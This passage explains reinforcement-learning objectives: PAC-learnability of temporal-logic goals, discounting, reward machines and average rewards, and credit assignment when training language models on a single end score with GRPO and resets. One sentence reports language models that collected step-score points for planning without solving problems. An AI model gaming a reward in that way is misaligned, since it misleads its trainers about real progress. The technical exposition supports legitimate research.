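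Spreading the utility over the run is still worthwhile, because the agent then gets feedback before the run ends and can use standard planning methods. For some tasks, writing the machine may be the easiest way to state the goal. For example, "First get the coffee, then go to the office" already describes the two states of the machine for the coffee task.

### Learning goals that have no time limit

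Some goals that are easy to state are impossible to learn reliably. Yang, Littman and Carbin's 2021 paper describes an agent that must reach a state h by choosing between two actions. At each attempt, the first action leads to h with probability p, and the second leads to a trap with the same probability. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. An agent that always takes the first action is certain to reach h eventually, while one that always takes the second never will.

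Until something happens, the agent can only guess which action is right. If each attempt has probability p of making something happen, the probability that something happens within N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. When p is one in a billion, this is only 0.1% after a million attempts. However many attempts the agent makes, they are almost certainly useless if p is small enough.

A learning method is probably approximately correct (PAC) if it is very likely to find a nearly optimal policy within a number of samples that one can state in advance. That number may depend on how many states and actions there are, but not on the unknown probabilities. Yang and colleagues prove that such a guarantee exists for an LTL goal exactly when some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. An example is a ∧ X a, which requires a to be true in the first two steps. F goal,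 G up and the more complicated goals in the table above don't qualify.

Reaching h requires no memory, so memory is not what makes these goals hard to learn. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, show that a PAC-learning guarantee exists whenever, for any tolerance, runs that agree for enough initial steps have values within that tolerance of each other. Discounted rewards meet this condition even when they come from a reward machine. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, for example, runs that agree for the first 688 steps differ in value by at most 0.1. F goal does not meet the condition, because two runs can agree for any number of steps before one reaches the goal and the other never does.

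Discounting makes the guarantee possible partly by making the choice of action matter less. If reaching h earns 1, p is one in a billion and γ is 0.99, the right action is worth about one ten-millionth and the wrong action is worth nothing. Both are nearly optimal, so an agent that guesses wrong still meets the guarantee.

One can also discount the logic itself. In Alur and colleagues' version, F p has the value λⁿ if p first becomes true at step n, where λ is a discount factor, and G p has the value 1 − λⁿ if p first fails at step n. This logic is PAC-learnable, but discounting changes what its formulas mean. The value of F G p is the highest value of λⁿ(1 − λᵐ) over all unbroken stretches during which p is true, where n is the step at which a stretch starts and m is its length. With λ = 0.99, a pendulum that stays up for the first 1,000 steps and then falls for good gets a value of 0.99996.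 A pendulum that swings up at step 200 and stays up forever gets only 0.13, although only the second pendulum satisfies the original goal.

Discounting can create a need for memory. No run can satisfy both G p and F ¬p, since p would have to be true forever and also fail at some point. Under discounting, if p first fails after n steps, the combination's value is the lower of 1 − λⁿ and λⁿ, which is highest when λⁿ is about ½. With λ = 0.99, the agent should keep p true for 69 steps and then make it false, which requires it to count the steps. Alur and colleagues show that when all operators share one discount factor, some reward machine reproduces the values of the formula. With several discount factors, the best policy may need unlimited memory.

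Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, keep the original meaning but require more information. Their ε-recurrence time is the number of steps T after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the agent has entered a set of states it will never leave and visited every state in it twice. In the example with h and the trap, T is about 3,000 steps if p is 0.001 and ε is 0.05, and about 3 billion if p is one in a billion. Their algorithm treats any action it has not tried often enough as certain to lead to success, so the agent keeps exploring. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in T, the numbers of states and actions, and the desired accuracy and confidence.

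The designer has to supply T, which is hard to know in an unfamiliar environment. A designer who knows only the smallest transition probability can calculate an upper limit on T, but this limit is very conservative. With five states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, it is about 3 million steps.

Le and colleagues translate logical goals into average rewards. Their petrol station example shows why this requires memory. A car can stay at home or drive to the station and back, and it should visit the station exactly once. With Markov rewards, a car that makes one trip and then stays at home forever has the same average reward as a car that never leaves. A reward machine can track whether the car has made zero, one or more visits, and give a reward of 1 per step while the count is one. The car that makes one trip then averages 1, and the car that never leaves averages 0.

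The same method works for the goal of eventually delivering a parcel, which no discounted sum of bounded state utilities can express. If the agent receives 0 at every step before delivery and 1 at every step after, its long-run average is 1 however late it delivers, and 0 if it never does.

Rewarding each visit does not capture a goal such as visiting a door again and again, because it favors frequent visits. At a reward of 1 per visit, a plan with an even chance of standing at the door forever or never getting there averages 0.5 per step. A plan that is certain to visit every tenth step averages only 0.1, although only this second plan is sure to satisfy the goal. If the designer instead rewarded the robot for being anywhere from which it can always return to the door, the robot could collect the full reward in the yard without ever going back. Le and colleagues' machine selects a loop that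 satisfies the goal, with one action for each state on it, and gives a reward of 1 for each step that follows the loop.

They prove that such a translation exists for every LTL goal and, more generally, for every ω-regular goal, which is one that a finite automaton can check on infinite runs. The designer doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. An agent can then learn the best policy by approximately solving a series of discounted problems, which brings discounting back as a method of computation. This doesn't contradict the earlier impossibility result, because the agent reaches the best policy only in the limit and nobody can say in advance how many samples it will need.

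### One score for a finished answer

Developers often use a utility on whole runs to train language models to reason. For example, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer to a math problem, and a program checks the answer. In *GRPO-λ* (2025), a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word, and the state is the sequence of tokens so far. Because the state contains the whole history, the score is also a utility on the final state.

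A single score at the end avoids the trouble Cheng and colleagues had with summed step scores, where models collected points for planning without solving anything. But it makes credit assignment hard, because it doesn't show which steps helped. Zhang (2026) reports in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 tokens per problem on a 2025 mathematics competition, and all the tokens in each solution share one score.

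A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same problem and compares each score with the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25. Every token in a correct answer then gets a credit of 0.75, and every token in a wrong answer gets −0.25, before any rescaling. Training therefore discourages the sound steps in a wrong answer and encourages the mistakes in a correct one. Over many answers, good steps should receive more credit than bad ones, but *InT* (2026) warns that noise in the credit can overwhelm the learning signal when answers have hundreds of steps.

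A more precise credit for a step is the amount by which it changes the model's chance of success. If V(h) is the probability that the model will get the right answer after writing h, step t has the credit

V(h·t) − V(h)

This is the same conversion from run utilities to rewards, with the expected score in place of u. The credits for all the steps add up to the final score minus the chance of success at the start.

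V is unknown, but the model can estimate it by going back to a point in its answer and finishing from there several times. If six out of ten attempts succeed from just before a step and only one in ten succeeds from just after it, the step has a credit of about −0.5. Doing this for every token in a 23,000-token answer would take 230,000 attempts, so the choice of where to go back matters. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) has the model identify the faulty step in a wrong answer, go back there and learn from several new endings. This consistently worked better than GRPO or going back to random steps.

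The problem is harder when a model acts in an environment, for example by repairing software. Zhang cites a setup in which agents took about 64 turns and used about 131,000 tokens per task. One wrong command on the third turn then gets the same penalty as dozens of good actions after it. The text may also omit things that affect the outcome, and Zhang proves that it can then be impossible to tell whether an action helped or hurt.

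Suppose an agent restarts a server in half of its runs, exactly when the server has a fault that doesn't appear in the text, and every run succeeds. The faulty servers may have needed the restart, and it would have done the others no harm. Or the faulty servers might have recovered anyway, and a restart would have broken the others. Restarting raises the average chance of success by 50 percentage points in the first case and lowers it by 50 in the second, but the text, actions and scores are identical in both. To find out which is true, researchers would have to return a server to the same hidden condition and try both actions.
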